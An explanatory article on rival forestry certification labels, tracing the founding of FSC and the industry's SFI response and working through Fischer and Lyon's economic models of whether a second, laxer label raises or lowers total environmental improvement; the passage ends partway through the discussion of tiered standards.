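# Competition between industry-sponsored and NGO-sponsored standards and certification labels

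## What certification labels do and how two rival forestry labels arose

A certification label is a mark on a product, or beside a firm's name, that buyers can take as evidence that the maker meets a written set of requirements, called a standard. A standard's stringency is the amount of improvement it demands, and its sponsor is the organisation that sets it. Such labels cover coffee, fish, clothing, tourism and much else. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon cite a directory that listed 410 environmental labels in 2014.

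The sponsor of a certification label is often an advocacy group or a coalition of such non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Sometimes it is the trade association of the industry those groups criticise, and several markets have both kinds of label. American builders can use LEED, the green-building standard of the nonprofit US Green Building Council, or Green Globes, which Fischer and Lyon describe as weaker. Industry groups promote Green Globes because LEED restricts certain plastics and forest products. In timber, NGOs led the founding of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA), the trade group of US timber and paper companies, responded by setting up the rival Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

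### Why a mill needs a label

Picture two pine planks in a hardware shop. One came from a forest whose owner replants promptly and leaves the trees along the streams standing. The other came from a hillside that a less careful owner stripped down to the water. The planks have the same length, strength and colour. A buyer cannot tell them apart at the till, and ten years of using one as a shelf will not help either. Economists call such a quality a credence attribute: buyers cannot check it even after using the product. (Colour is different, since anyone can see it in the shop, and so is a tendency to warp, which shows soon enough at home.)

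Suppose good forestry adds $1 to the cost of a plank, and buyers would pay $2 more for a plank they knew came from a well-managed forest. Without a label, they can't tell which planks do, so all planks sell at the same price, and a mill that buys from well-managed forests earns $1 less on each. Fischer and Lyon conclude that without labels no firm has a reason to improve, even in a market where every consumer would prefer the greener product.

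If buyers trust a label, a mill that spends an extra $1 a plank on careful logging can charge a $2 price premium and come out $1 ahead. A mill that buys from steep or fragile land, where the same care costs $3 a plank, still does better to stay out. Firms therefore join or stay out depending on what improvement costs them, and the number that join depends on how much the standard requires.

*Forest Certification* (Fischer, Aguilar and colleagues, 2005) reported that producers had struggled to get higher prices for certified wood. Much of the demand came from large retailers. *Forest Certification Programs*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that environmental groups boycotted the hardware chain Home Depot in the late 1990s over tropical deforestation, after which Home Depot began to stock FSC wood and other retailers followed. For many mills, the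 reward for certifying was therefore probably keeping a big customer rather than charging more. The label serves the same purpose for retailers as for shoppers, since neither can tell from a plank how the forest was managed.

### Who sets, who checks and who pays

A certification scheme has four parties. The standard setter writes the requirements. The label holder is the forest owner, mill or printer that wants to use the mark. An auditor, usually a private inspection firm, checks whether the applicant complies, and an accreditor decides which auditors are qualified.

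According to Fischer and colleagues, auditors read management plans and compliance records, look for evidence in the field and interview staff. An SFI applicant must correct a major failing before it gets its certificate and a minor one before the next audit. FSC auditors may also set conditions, some of which the company can meet after certification. Because wood passes through many businesses between the forest and the shop, sawmills and wholesalers need their own certificates, which the trade calls chain-of-custody certification.

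In both NGO and industry schemes, the company under inspection pays the inspector. That gives the inspector some reason to be lenient, and accreditation exists partly to counter it. The accreditor, in turn, generally depends on fees from the auditors. FSC accredited its own auditors until 2005, when a separate company called Accreditation Services International took over the programme, according to FSC's *Our History*. SFI turned to an outside body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to ANSI's *SFI Issues Open Letter on Value of Forest Conservation Programs* (2011), a joint service in which ANSI accredits the firms that audit wood suppliers began in 2007. Société Générale de Surveillance, a Swiss inspection company, has audited for both FSC and SFI, and in the early 2000s it accounted for 57% of all FSC-certified forest.

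The two kinds of scheme differ financially in who funds the sponsor. Fischer and Lyon assume that foundation grants and citizens' donations support an NGO sponsor, while trade-association dues support an industry sponsor. They add that NGO certifiers are typically close to bankruptcy. At least when an industry scheme is founded, the firms that will have to meet its rules also pay for writing them.

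### How the NGOs came to found FSC

Environmental groups had first hoped for rules from governments. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, negotiators discussed a legally binding convention on forests. Developing countries opposed it, mostly out of concern for their trade, and the summit produced only the Statement of Forest Principles, a non-binding set of guidelines. The following year the World Wildlife Fund, Greenpeace and other NGOs, together with some retailers and social organisations, founded FSC at an assembly in Toronto. (FSC itself often gives 1994, the year in which it became a legal entity in Mexico.)

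The idea predated the Rio summit. FSC's first director, Synnott (2021), dates it to between 1987 and 1990 in *Notes on the early years of FSC*, and FSC Africa's *History of FSC* mentions a 1990 meeting of timber users, traders and campaigners in California. The summit closed off the alternative. In *Certifying Forests and Factories*, the sociologist Bartley (2003) emphasizes activist campaigns against companies and the neo-liberal politics of the period rather than the summit.

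Boycotting timber lowers the value of forest land, and owners whose trees are worth little have less reason to keep them. FSC US's *Our History* gives this as the founders' reason for seeking an alternative to boycotts. In practice, certification and boycotts worked together. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, describe FSC's label as a "carrot" that campaigners could offer alongside the "stick" of the boycott.

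The founders designed FSC so that business would not control it. Its members vote in three chambers, environmental, social and economic. Each chamber has a third of the votes, divided equally between developed and developing countries. Governments have no vote. The chambers agreed on nine principles, later ten, on matters such as the land rights of indigenous peoples, the welfare of forest workers, biological diversity and the role of plantations. Regional groups turn these principles into detailed rules for local forests. Lawson and Cashore call the result prescriptive, meaning that it specifies what a forest manager must do or achieve in the forest.

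Calling FSC's mark an NGO label is therefore a simplification, though a fair one. Home Depot has sat in the economic chamber, and Hubert Kwisthout, who has been involved since before the Toronto meeting, says in an FSC UK retrospective that FSC is neither a trade body nor an NGO. But an early notice in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described it as an "NGO-initiated effort", and commercial interests cannot outvote the other two chambers.

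### The industry's answer

The American timber companies soon followed, and AF&PA announced SFI in October 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry representatives wrote the first version without outsiders, and a company could choose which criteria to measure itself against and then report its own compliance. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative of the American Forest & Paper Association* (Barneycastle, 2001) does, however, mention an independent panel of forestry experts that reviewed the industry's compliance each year.

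BuildingGreen's *Forest Products Industry Stretches for Sustainability* (1995) considered the fourteen pages of guidelines a real compromise that protected stream banks, wildlife habitat and "special sites" but explicitly accepted fertilisers and herbicides. However, SFI included no independent certification, and by late 1996 BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) was reporting that the association had been criticised for this.

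SFI had wide reach because the American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA) made SFI's principles a condition of membership. AF&PA's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999) put its members' share of industrial timberland in the United States at about 90%.

Histories of SFI date its start to 1994, 1995 or 1996, apparently because they are dating different events. Barneycastle gives 14 October 1994, the month the programme was announced. In May 1995, BuildingGreen described an association that was still settling details and preparing a full launch for that December, which is probably why both Fischer and colleagues and Sampson, in *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, write 1995. WOODWEB's *Forest management* (2001) says the members adopted the programme on 1 January 1996. Weyerhaeuser, a member company, sensibly separates the stages in *What is the Sustainable Forestry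 Initiative*, giving a launch in 1994, working guidelines from 1995 and a standard with third-party audits from 1998. The 1994 date, one year after Toronto, matters most for deciding which label was a response to the other.

Later in the 1990s, landowners and the forest-products industry in Europe likewise created Pan European Forest Certification as an alternative to FSC. In 2003 it became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), a name that suited its growing membership outside Europe. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmarks and lets them use a common label. In 2005 it endorsed SFI, which joined a worldwide network that later came to cover more forest than FSC.

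On 20 May 2005, a group of NGOs ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* denouncing SFI as "a historic greenwashing effort to blur the public's trust in ecolabeling". Greenwashing means presenting ordinary business as environmental care. The NGOs also compared an industry that measures its own sustainability to a fox guarding a henhouse.

The complaint about self-measurement applied more to the SFI of 1994 than to the SFI of 2005, since by Sampson's count third parties had certified more than 34 million hectares under the programme by 2002. The complaint about blurred trust is harder to resolve with better audits, because shoppers may still mistake an easy standard for a strict one even when the audit is honest. The writer Jon Entine defended SFI in an opinion piece some years later, calling the differences between the two schemes slight and mostly ideological and accusing campaigners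 of bullying companies into dropping SFI.

### Strict or lax

Even without the hostility, a rival to FSC was always likely. The political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore explained why in a 2007 article, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011). A new scheme with a strict standard first attracts firms that already come close to meeting it, because they gain outside approval at little cost. In FSC's case, these were companies such as Collins Pine in Oregon. Because such firms need to change so little, certifying them does little to improve forestry. Larger improvements would have to come from the other firms, which would have to spend heavily to qualify.

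Unless demand or price premiums rise a good deal, the scheme can attract those firms only by lowering its requirements. NGOs take the early joiners' compliance as proof that the standard can be met, and they want it kept or raised. So they turn to boycotts and public shaming, which make it more expensive to stay out. Companies first reply that existing law is adequate. When that fails, their associations start their own schemes. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, make the same link, using forestry as the example. They write that industry may develop competing standards where the architects of a scheme refuse to lower theirs.

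As Fischer and Lyon restate the dilemma, only a small fraction of firms can meet a strict standard, but one that most firms can meet may be too loose to achieve much. Whichever kind comes first leaves room for a rival to offer the other. In American timber the strict standard came first, but if a lax industry label had come first, NGOs could have offered a stricter label to the firms that did more.

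One natural measure of whether the new label does any good is total improvement, which is stringency multiplied by participation (the share of firms that certify), summed over all the labels in the market. Suppose that 20 of 100 mills meet a strict standard that demands 10 units of improvement each, for a total of 200. An industry label then enters, demanding only 4 units. If 30 mills that had been doing nothing join it and 5 strict mills switch to it, the forests gain 120 units and lose 30, so the total rises to 290. If only 10 idle mills join and 15 strict mills switch, the forests gain 40 units and lose 90, so the total falls to 150. The sponsor of the strict standard may also change its demands once it has a competitor, which could raise or lower the total.

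## A model of two rival labels

The totals of 290 and 150 in the 100-mill example rested on guesses about how many idle mills would join the industry label and how many strict ones would switch to it. Fischer and Lyon instead derive such numbers from a model in which each firm chooses the label that earns it the most money, and each sponsor sets its standard knowing this. They find that adding an industry label to an NGO label can raise total improvement, lower it or leave it unchanged, even if every label is honest and every buyer understands it. The result depends on what buyers will pay and on how the cost of improvement varies from firm to firm.

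### Which firms certify

Let p(s) be the price that buyers pay for a product they know was made to a standard of stringency s. The price rises with s, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Buyers who pay a good deal more for some care in logging pay only a little more again for extreme care. A product without a label sells for p(0). One unit of improvement costs a firm θ, which covers both the expense of certification and the changes in production. A firm that certifies therefore earns

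p(s) − θs

and it certifies if this is more than p(0), the income of a firm that does nothing. Rearranging gives the condition

θ < (p(s) − p(0)) / s.

The cutoff on the right-hand side is the price premium divided by the number of units of improvement needed to earn it. A firm joins if a unit of improvement costs it less than the average premium buyers pay per unit.

In their main example, Fischer and Lyon take p(s) to be the natural logarithm of 1 + s. A standard of 2 earns a premium of 1.10, and the cutoff is 0.55. A standard of 9 is four and a half times as strict but earns only about twice the premium, 2.30, so the cutoff falls to 0.26. Tightening a standard always lowers the cutoff, and the participating firms with the highest costs leave.

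### One sponsor alone

The NGO in the model tries to maximize total improvement, which is stringency times participation. The industry association tries to maximize the total profit of all firms, certified or not. In the first case, only one of them offers a label.

In a 2008 draft of the article, Fischer and Lyon give an example in which firms' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a label with standard s earns a premium of s − s²/2. Firms certify if their cost is below the premium divided by s, or 1 − s/2, which is therefore also the share that certify. The NGO maximizes the total improvement, s(1 − s/2), by setting a standard of 1. Half the firms certify, for a total of 1/2. The industry association does best with a weaker standard of 2/3, which attracts two-thirds of the firms but achieves a slightly smaller total of 4/9.

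It takes a proof to show that an NGO would be stricter than an industry association, because the NGO has one reason to be stricter and one to be more lenient. When a sponsor tightens its standard a little, a few firms at the cutoff leave. The industry association does not mind losing them, because they were only breaking even on the label. It looks at the firms that stay, each of which gets a slightly higher price and bears a slightly higher cost, and it stops tightening when the extra price equals the average θ of the certified firms. The NGO loses s units of improvement with each firm that leaves, which is a reason to be more lenient than the industry. But it does not count the extra cost to the firms that stay, which is a reason to be stricter.

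Fischer and Lyon prove in their Proposition 1 that the NGO ends up stricter under a fairly mild condition on costs. At the standard the industry likes best, the NGO would still gain by tightening if

F(θ) > f(θ) × (θ − average cost of the certified firms),

where θ is now the cutoff, F(θ) is the share of firms with costs below it, and f(θ) measures how thickly firms crowd around it. The left side is the gain, one more unit from every certified firm. The right side is the loss from departures. The inequality could fail if a great bunch of firms sat just at the cutoff, ready to leave together.

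Log-concavity rules that out. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never bends upwards, which in practice means a single hump without heavy tails. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all log-concave. The proof uses a theorem from *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004), which shows that if a density is log-concave, so are its cumulative distribution and the integral of that distribution. The paper also studies the gap between an item and the average of everything ranked below it, which widens as one moves up the scale when the density is log-concave. In the label model, this is the gap between the certified firm with the highest cost and the average certified firm, and its widening is equivalent to the inequality above.

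A government that cared about both profits and improvement would choose a standard somewhere between the two.

### Two labels at once

Now let both labels exist, with the NGO's standard sₙ above the industry's standard sᵢ. A firm that is deciding whether to take the industry label still compares it with doing nothing, so the cutoff for certifying at all is

(p(sᵢ) − p(0)) / sᵢ.

A firm that is considering the NGO label has a better fallback than before. It asks whether the additional premium over the industry label covers the additional cost, and it chooses the NGO label if its θ is below

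(p(sₙ) − p(sᵢ)) / (sₙ − sᵢ).

The table shows the calculation for four firms when p(s) is the logarithm of 1 + s and the standards are 9 and 1.53. The middle columns list the profit each label would add compared with no label.

| Cost θ | Gain from NGO label | Gain from industry label | Choice with NGO label only | Choice with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | NGO | NGO |
| 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.59 | NGO | Industry |
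| 0.50 | −2.20 | 0.16 | None | Industry |
| 0.80 | −4.90 | −0.30 | None | None |

NGOs worry about the firm with a cost of 0.22, which could meet the strict standard at a profit, and did, but earns more by meeting the weaker one. Defenders of industry labels have in mind the firm with a cost of 0.50, which would do nothing without such a label.

If the NGO tightens its standard, some of its firms drop to the industry label, but the total number of labeled firms stays the same. If the industry association tightens its standard, some firms give up certification, and others switch from the NGO label to the industry label because it now earns a better price. So the closer the industry standard is to the NGO's, the more firms switch from the NGO label. A very lax industry label mostly draws firms that the NGO could never have attracted.

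The industry association has its own reason to set its standard apart from the NGO's. As before, it chooses the standard at which the extra price equals the average cost of the firms using its label. But the lowest-cost firms now use the NGO's label, which raises the average cost of those left. Each further unit of improvement earns less than the one before, so the association has to lower its standard for the extra price to match that higher average. Some high-cost firms gain because they can now certify profitably. Firms with middling costs, which were willing to do more, lose because they now receive a lower price.

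Fischer and Lyon also consider the reverse case, in which the industry's standard is the stricter one. The association would then keep only low-cost firms and make its standard stricter than it would have chosen alone. In both cases it moves its standard away from the NGO's, much as two companies selling a better and a cheaper version of a product gain by making the versions more different.

The NGO's reply is harder to predict. It will never copy the industry's standard, because a slightly higher one could get more from some firms without driving any out of certification. How much higher it goes depends on the firms at its new cutoff. The NGO has fewer participants than before, so it gains less from asking each for another unit. But a firm that leaves now falls to the industry's standard rather than to nothing, so the NGO also loses less from each departure.

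Whether the NGO tightens or loosens its standard depends on how many firms have costs near the new cutoff, which the rival label has lowered. Consider a distribution of costs with a single peak. If the NGO's cutoff was already below the peak, few firms are near the new one, so tightening drives few away and the NGO tightens. If the cutoff was well above the peak, the new one has more firms near it. Tightening would drive many of them away, so the NGO loosens its standard to keep them. If costs are evenly spread, the opposing effects cancel and the NGO leaves its standard unchanged.

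Each sponsor's best standard thus depends on the other's. The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a pair of standards at which neither sponsor could do better by changing its own.

### An industry with evenly spread costs

In a full worked example, Fischer and Lyon spread firms' costs evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 and keep the logarithmic price. The table adds two calculated columns to their results, one for total improvement and one for added profit, which is the combined gain of all certified firms compared with a market without labels.

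| Labels on offer | NGO standard | NGO participation | Industry standard | Industry participation | Total improvement | Added profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 | 0.22 |

(The results table in the article gives the industry's standard beside the NGO's as 1.629. This is evidently a misprint for the 1.529 in the text, which solves the industry's equation and matches the printed price of 0.928.)

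When each label is alone, the NGO's standard is about four times as strict as the industry's, but that ratio shouldn't be read as an estimate because it depends on the lowest cost the model assumes. When costs are evenly spread, the NGO's best standard is the one that would earn the lowest-cost firm the most money. That standard is 9 if the lowest cost is 0.1 and 19 if it is 0.05. As the lowest cost approaches zero, the standard grows without limit, and the NGO relies on a single firm to make unlimited improvements for free. Fischer and Lyon set the lowest cost at 0.1 to avoid this.

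When the industry label is introduced, the NGO loses nearly half its firms, but the share of firms with any label rises from 15.6% to 50.7%. Total improvement does not change, so judging by the number of labeled firms would overstate the industry label's benefit, and judging by the NGO's membership would overstate its harm.

Fischer and Lyon split the change in total improvement into three parts:

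- the change in the NGO's standard, times the share of firms that stay with the NGO;
- minus the drop from the NGO's old standard to the industry's, times the share of firms that switch;
- plus the industry's standard, times the share of firms that had no label and now join.

In this example the NGO does not change its standard, so the first part is zero. About 7.2% of firms switch, and each gives up 7.47 units, a loss of 0.537. About 35.1% of firms join, and each adds 1.53 units, a gain of 0.537.

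It looks like a coincidence, but Fischer and Lyon show in their Proposition 7 that with evenly spread costs an industry label never changes the total. They leave out the steps, which are short and help with everything that follows. Call the NGO's cutoff when it is alone A, its lower cutoff beside the industry label B, and the industry's cutoff C. Firms with costs between B and A switch, and firms with costs between A and C join. If the NGO keeps its standard, the cutoff formulas give

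(sₙ − sᵢ)(A − B) = p(sᵢ) − p(0) − sᵢA = sᵢ(C − A).

The left side is the improvement that each switching firm gives up, multiplied by the width of the range of costs in which firms switch. The right side is the improvement that each joining firm adds, multiplied by the width of the range in which firms join. The two sides are equal for any price function and any pair of standards. When costs are evenly spread, the number of firms in a range is proportional to its width, so the total loss equals the total gain.

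The same equation applies when costs are not evenly spread. Total improvement rises if firms are more densely concentrated in the cost range where they join than in the range where they switch, and falls if the reverse is true. This holds exactly as long as the NGO keeps its standard fixed. If the NGO adjusts its standard in response to the industry's, the total can only be higher than if it had made no change, because the NGO maximises total improvement.

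The small example from the draft gives the same result. When both labels are available, the NGO keeps its standard at 1 and certifies a quarter of the firms. The industry lowers its standard from 2/3 to 1/2 and certifies half of the firms. Weighted by these shares, the standards again total 1/2.

Firms gain in these examples, but forests do not. Adding the industry label to the NGO's doubles the added profit, from 0.11 to 0.22, which is reason enough for an association to launch one. More surprisingly, the industry also earns more with both labels than with its own label alone. Fischer and Lyon prove this generally in Proposition 6. The association could always keep the standard it would have chosen by itself, and low-cost firms would then adopt the NGO label only if it paid them better. On this reasoning, a trade association that wanted the NGO label gone would be making a mistake. The model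 leaves out boycotts, which help explain the hostility between the two camps in forestry.

A second label always raises profits, so a government that values profits as well as improvement might reasonably accept some loss of improvement. Fischer and Lyon make this point, but they also warn governments against leaving the market for labels to the invisible hand.

### Other prices and other spreads of cost

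Few industries have costs spread perfectly evenly across firms. When the distribution of costs is humped, the equations have no closed-form solution, so Fischer and Lyon solved the model numerically for a range of cases, varying the shape of the price premium and the distribution of costs.

They used three price functions. The "regular" function is ln(1 + s), as before. The "bowed" function, 0.5 ln(1 + 10s), gives a high premium for a modest standard and adds little for a strict one. The "flat" function, 2 ln(1 + s/4), gives a low premium for a modest standard but keeps rising as the standard gets stricter. At a standard of 1, the premiums are 0.69, 1.20 and 0.45, while at a standard of 9 all three are close to 2.3.

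For costs they used the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Equal values give a symmetric distribution, and larger values make it narrower. With a = b = 5, most firms have costs near the middle of the range and few are very cheap or very expensive. This is what happened in that case when an industry label joined the NGO's:

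| Price premium | NGO participation alone | NGO participation with rival | NGO's standard | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53% | about 18% | Tightens | Falls |
| Bowed | 80% | 20% | Loosens | Falls steeply |
| Flat | 16% | 5% | Tightens | Rises |

The industry label does the most damage when the premium is bowed, meaning that buyers pay generously for modest improvement. With that premium, the NGO alone can certify 80% of the industry, all but the firms with the highest costs. When the industry label arrives, every firm certifies to one label or the other. But because the NGO had already certified most firms, only 20% of the industry is newly certified, while 60% steps down from the NGO label to the industry one.

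Under the flat premium, the NGO label alone attracts only the 16% of firms with the lowest costs, at the low end of the hump-shaped distribution. When the industry label enters, it takes 11% of firms from the NGO and attracts about 13% that had no label, from a part of the cost range where there are more firms. Because few firms are near the NGO's new cutoff, it tightens its standard for the 5% that remain, and the total rises.

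Under the regular premium, the NGO's cutoff starts close to the peak of the hump. The NGO loses two-thirds of its firms and tightens its standard for the rest, but total improvement falls. A stricter NGO standard therefore does not prove that competition helped.

Fischer and Lyon also kept the regular premium and changed the distribution of costs. They report that competition did harm where costs were "skewed toward high costs", a phrase that can mislead because skew in statistics refers to the side with the long tail, not the side where most cases lie. In an industry skewed toward high costs, most firms can therefore improve cheaply and a few face high costs. In their example, with a = 2 and b = 5, the average cost is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

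Suppose that 90 of 100 mills draw on flat, accessible land, where improvement is cheap, and 10 on steep slopes, where it is costly. The NGO can set a demanding standard and still sign up most of the 90. An industry label then adds little except an easier option for mills that were already doing more. If instead only 10 specialist mills can improve cheaply, an NGO on its own must either set a strict standard and certify hardly anyone, or relax it and lose the improvements the specialists could have made. Adding an industry label gives the other 90 a standard they can meet, while the specialists can go on meeting the strict one. Fischer and Lyon found that competition helped in this second kind of industry, where most firms are costly to improve but a few are cheap. The narrow symmetric distribution was among the harmful cases, because the two labels were competing for the same firms.

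In slides from January 2008, Fischer and Lyon say more simply that rival labels are more likely to help if firms' costs are broadly spread. This is a fair rule of thumb, but breadth alone is not enough, because the second label achieves nothing under a uniform distribution, which is very broad. To help, the second label has to bring in more firms, relative to the width of the cost range, than it draws away.

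In all of Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry loosened its standard, the NGO lost participants, and both total participation and industry profits rose. When the NGO loosened its standard too, total improvement always fell, but the NGO's loosening did not cause the fall. Fischer and Lyon point out in the 2008 draft that an NGO changes its standard only when this reduces the damage, so the loosening is a sign that it has lost many firms and is trying to win some back. When the NGO tightened its standard, total improvement rose in some cases and fell in others.

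The cases show which features of an industry matter, but they are neither exhaustive nor randomly chosen, so we cannot determine whether competition is usually good or bad by counting them.

Some simulations, including the one with the flat premium, had a second equilibrium in which the industry offered the stricter label and the NGO the laxer one. With the flat premium, the industry would have preferred this second equilibrium. Fischer and Lyon set these equilibria aside, partly because they know of no real market with this pattern. They found such equilibria only where adding an industry label laxer than the NGO's would also have raised total improvement.

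They also suggest how an industry might change over time. At first, a few specialists have learned to improve cheaply and everyone else finds it expensive, so a second label is useful. As the knowledge spreads, firms' costs become more similar and competition between the labels begins to do harm. Eventually most firms can improve cheaply and a few laggards cannot, and merging the labels would serve the environment better. This sequence is plausible, but the simulations support only each stage separately, because firms in the model have fixed costs and learn nothing. Testing the sequence would require cost data that hardly anyone has, so Fischer and Lyon propose using firm size as a proxy.

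### What the model assumes

In the model, every certified firm meets its label's standard, and buyers know exactly what each label requires. The harm in the simulations therefore does not come from fraud or from buyers confusing the labels, so a critic of industry labels can rely on the model without claiming that anyone has been deceived.

The model also assumes that there are many small firms, none of which can influence prices or needs to consider what a particular competitor will do, and that no firm enters or leaves the industry. These assumptions fit forest owners and coffee growers better than they fit a market with a handful of large producers. *Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) instead models two firms that compete on price. Either firm can adopt a label to set its product apart, and the more the two products differ, the less the firms have to undercut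 each other. This gives the industry sponsor a reason to set a strict standard, which it lacks when firms are small and numerous. Li finds that if the cost of producing each unit rises fast enough with its environmental quality, the industry sets the same standard the NGO would have set without a rival. Total improvement is again the same as with a single NGO label, but for a different reason.

All buyers in the model have the same tastes, and the price they pay for one label does not depend on what the other label offers. In practice, a cheap plank with a green-looking label might well reduce what people will pay for the plank next to it. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) uses a different model, in which buyers differ and the products compete as substitutes. It also allows labels with several grades, whereas each sponsor in the 2014 model has a single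 pass-or-fail standard.

In the model, total improvement is the sum of each firm's improvement, so ten firms that improve by one unit each count the same as one firm that improves by ten. That is reasonable for a pollutant that mixes in the air, where only the total matters. It is less reasonable for a rare fish whose last spawning stream runs through one owner's land, because modest care on a thousand other properties won't save it. The sum can also understate what a lax but popular label achieves, if the first bit of care on each property brings most of the benefit. The model also assumes that all firms start with the same environmental record and that standards require a given amount of improvement on it. Many real standards require a fixed level of performance instead, so a firm that was already clean can qualify by doing very little.

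Lastly, the NGO in the model values improvement under either label equally and can respond to the industry label only by adjusting its own standard. Real NGOs also attack the rival label, as they did in the *New York Times* in 2005. Fischer and Lyon suggest such campaigns as a subject for later work, since they would lower what buyers pay for goods with the industry label. A successful campaign would keep some firms from leaving the NGO label, but it would also deter some firms that would otherwise have joined the industry label and made at least small improvements.

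## The case that an industry label weakens protection

Fischer and Lyon wrote in their 2008 draft that environmentalists resented SFI because they feared its weaker standard was undermining FSC. On this view, a timber company that needs a certificate to keep its customers would have had to change how it logs to satisfy FSC, but can now get a cheaper certificate from SFI. If FSC loses enough of these companies, it comes under pressure to relax its own rules. An industry that profits from its own label also has more to lose if a government legislates.

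Lyon has publicly argued that both competition between labels and labels not run by NGOs increase environmental damage, according to Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, an article by one of his opponents. This claim is stronger than the 2014 model supports, because a second label sometimes raises total improvement in that model.

Industry labels do seem to ask for less. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* scored 51 agricultural labels by the number and importance of their requirements, and found that the industry-sponsored ones were less stringent and provided fewer public benefits. But a lax label only does harm if it draws firms away from a strict one, or weakens the strict one, or gets in the way of a law. Nor does the newcomer have to belong to an industry. In the model in *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, rivalry among a fixed number of NGOs pushes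 standards up, but the arrival of NGOs with new labels pushes them down. (The same model finds that labels are often too strict to begin with, so the fall isn't all bad news.)

The 2014 model gave each sponsor a single pass-or-fail standard, so the NGO could not make its most obvious reply, which is to add an easier tier to keep the firms that cannot reach the top one. LEED, for example, has Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels. In *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*, Fischer and Lyon (2019) let both sponsors offer several tiers and found that competition then produces less protection than the NGO would have achieved alone.

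### Buyers who differ and two kinds of firm

The 2016 working paper sets out the model in full. Buyers' tastes for environmental quality, μ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer with taste μ values a product made to standard s at μs. There are n_A low-cost firms and n_B high-cost firms, measured as fractions of the number of buyers. Each firm makes one unit, and there are fewer firms than buyers, so some buyers go without a labeled product. Meeting standard s costs a low-cost firm c_A·s² and a high-cost firm c_B·s², so doubling the standard quadruples the cost.

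Suppose the low-cost firms meet an upper standard, s_A, and the high-cost firms meet a lower one, s_B. The keenest buyers take the upper-tier products and the next keenest take the lower-tier ones. The last buyer of a lower-tier product has a taste of 1 − n_A − n_B, which fixes the price:

p_B = s_B(1 − n_A − n_B).

A buyer with taste 1 − n_A is undecided between the tiers and will pay (s_A − s_B)(1 − n_A) extra for the upper one. Adding this to p_B gives

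p_A = s_A(1 − n_A) − s_B n_B.

The minus sign is the main change from the 2014 model. It means that the upper-tier price falls when a sponsor raises the lower standard, because buyers have a better alternative at a lower price.

A sponsor with two tiers also has to stop low-cost firms from drifting down. They could meet the lower standard very easily, so they stay in the upper tier only if the extra price covers the extra cost:

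(s_A − s_B)(1 − n_A) ≥ c_A(s_A² − s_B²).

Dividing both sides by s_A − s_B leaves

s_A + s_B ≤ (1 − n_A)/c_A.

A sponsor that already asks as much of low-cost firms as they will bear must lower the upper standard by one unit for every unit it adds to the lower one. An easier tier therefore means a weaker upper standard for the NGO, even when the NGO runs that tier itself.

### Two pass-or-fail labels

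Before adding tiers, Fischer and Lyon consider the case where each sponsor has one standard, and find two possible equilibria. In the "Normal" equilibrium, the NGO has the stricter label and the industry association the easier one, as in forestry. In the "Reverse" equilibrium, the association attracts the low-cost firms with a strict label, and the NGO tries to get as much improvement as it can from the high-cost firms. The 2014 model also had both equilibria, but there the Normal one always existed, whereas here its existence depends on the parameter values.

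In the Normal equilibrium, the association sets the standard it would have chosen for the whole industry. The NGO then asks the low-cost firms for as much as the shared budget allows. Compared with a market where the NGO alone offers a strict label, each high-cost firm contributes s_B instead of nothing, and each low-cost firm contributes s_B less. Total contributions therefore rise if most firms are high-cost.

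That is the favorable comparison, because an NGO alone might have set one moderate standard that every firm could meet. Allowing for this, Fischer and Lyon conclude that rivalry in the Normal pattern can increase protection only if high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones and the cost gap between them is wide. If the gap is narrow, rivalry always reduces protection. If it is very wide, the Normal pattern can break down, because the association would rather certify only the low-cost firms.

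For example, suppose n_A is 0.2 and n_B is 0.4, so that a third of the firms have low costs and 40% of buyers go without, and suppose c_A is 1 and c_B is 3. The strictest standard that low-cost firms can meet without a loss is 0.8, where the price (0.8 × 0.8) equals the cost (0.8²). For high-cost firms, the limit is 0.133.

An NGO with the only label would set its standard at 0.8. Only the low-cost firms would certify, for a total improvement of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A standard of 0.133, which every firm could meet, would produce half as much. An industry association with the only label would also target the low-cost firms, but it would set the standard at 0.4, which earns them the most money. Its profit would be 0.032, about three times what it could make from one standard for the whole industry.

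When both labels are on offer, the result is the Reverse equilibrium. The association keeps its standard of 0.4, which the low-cost firms prefer, and the NGO lowers its standard to 0.133 for the high-cost firms. Total improvement is 0.133 (0.08 from the low-cost firms and 0.053 from the high-cost firms), compared with 0.16 under the NGO alone. The industry's label reduces total improvement even though it is three times as strict as the NGO's, because without it the low-cost firms would have met a standard of 0.8. More generally, competition in the Reverse pattern helps only if the NGO by itself would have set an easy standard for all firms.

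### When both sponsors can offer tiers

If the NGO in this example can offer two tiers, still without a rival, it sets the lower standard at 0.133, the most that high-cost firms can bear, and the budget leaves 0.667 for the upper one. Total improvement rises from 0.16 to 0.187, because each unit moved from the upper standard to the lower one loses 0.2 of improvement and gains 0.4. If low-cost firms were in the majority, the NGO would not offer the lower tier.

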